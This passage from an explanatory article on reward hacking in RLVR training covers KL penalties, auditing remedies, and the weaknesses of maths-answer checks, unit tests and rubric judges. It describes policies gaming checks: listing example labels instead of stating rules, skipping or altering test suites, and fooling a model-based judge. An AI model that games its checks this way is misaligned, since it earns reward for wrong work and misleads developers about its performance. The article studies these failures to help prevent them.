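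| Policy | Correct | Hack | Fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 1% | 98.99% |
| β = 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.6% | 59.6% | 39.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.0% | 98.6% | 0.4% |

A strong penalty keeps hacks rare only by keeping correct answers rare too. But if the reference solved the problem once in 100 attempts and hacked it once in 10,000, the same penalty at β = 0.1 would give a policy that was correct 98.6% of the time. The penalty therefore works well on problems the reference can already solve without hacking and badly on problems it is more likely to hack than solve, which are often the ones developers most want to train on.

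Moya and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified hacks that models had picked up during earlier fine-tuning. Removing examples of such hacks from the fine-tuning data would make the reference model less likely to hack, and a KL penalty would tend to preserve that lower likelihood during reinforcement learning.

Without a penalty, the objective rewards hacks and correct responses equally, and the details of training determine which become more common. In the digit task, the model began with about equal shares of the two. If those odds held for each prompt, then at the optimum under a very small KL penalty, nearly every response would have passed and about half would have been correct, compared with the 2.2% that GRPO reached. A penalty might therefore have helped a good deal there, though about half the answers would still have been wrong. This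 calculation describes the exact optimum, which real training may not reach, as Skywork's experience with a small β suggests.

Direct experiments on this question are scarce. In a simulation, Moya and colleagues tried a different kind of regularisation, a penalty on the size of gradients, and the probability of hacks still rose. They explain in an appendix that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not determine which responses become more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about noisy checks. In its mathematical model, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their reference value at a rate proportional to how far they have moved, so it resists harmful changes and improvements equally.

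The researchers did find an effective remedy in the digit experiment. They audited some or all of the passing responses to check whether they were correct. They then calculated the update that would make the audited hacks rarer, removed any part of it that would change the overall pass rate, and added the rest to the ordinary update. Since the pass rate kept rising as before, probability taken from hacks went to correct responses. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every passing response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. A simple rule can audit digit sequences, but auditing a large program or a long proof could take an expert many hours.

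### Answers, tests and rubrics

Developers use the word "verifiable" for checks that deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Check | What it measures | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answer | Whether the final answer matches a known one | Whether the reasoning is valid, and whether the answer was a guess |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right output for the tested inputs | Other inputs, security, readability and interference with the tests |
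| Rubric scored by a model | Whether the judge thinks a response meets the listed criteria | Criteria that nobody listed, and the judge's own mistakes |

The mathematics check is hard to exploit partly because developers choose questions that suit it. Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions, where a guess among four options would pass a quarter of the time. *DAPO* uses only integer answers and has a language model rewrite questions to produce them. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asks for a + b + c. Integers can be compared with almost no errors, but the conversion loses some information. Both (2 + √5)/4 and (1 + √7)/3 become 11, so a wrong solution can occasionally pass. A policy would struggle to reproduce such coincidences across thousands of problems, so they are more like random errors than a weakness it could exploit.

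The more common failure in mathematics is rejecting a correct answer because of its format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reduces this with a hybrid check, in which a language model reviews only the answers that a fixed rule has rejected. The hybrid recognises about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepts are correct. That last figure was measured on a fixed set of responses. During training, a policy that found a way to fool the language model would gain reward for wrong answers, because the model reviews every answer the rule rejects.

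*Reasoning over Mathematical Objects* (2026) trained models with rule-based and model-based checks. The choice mattered less for contest problems with numerical answers, but a strong model-based check became very important when answers were harder to verify. The developers with the most to gain from training on more complex answers therefore have to rely on model-based checks, which a policy is more likely to exploit than rule-based ones.

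Unit tests can check the cases they cover precisely, but they don't check anything else. Moya and colleagues cite a similar gap in tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Helff and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, and these answers passed because the check tested only those examples. Testing on new hidden examples would catch this shortcut. A test suite that the policy can skip or alter needs a different fix, such as running the tests where the policy's code can't reach them.

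A rubric divides a judgement into smaller questions, some of which are easy to answer reliably, such as whether an essay discusses a required topic. The judge must still decide whether the discussion is accurate or insightful. When a language model scores these qualities, the reward has the same weaknesses as any learned reward model. Lambert says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and the results for mathematics support him, but they do not justify assuming the same of rubric scores. A developer who trains on rubric scores without a KL penalty needs some other protection, such as regular human audits of the current policy's highest-scoring responses.
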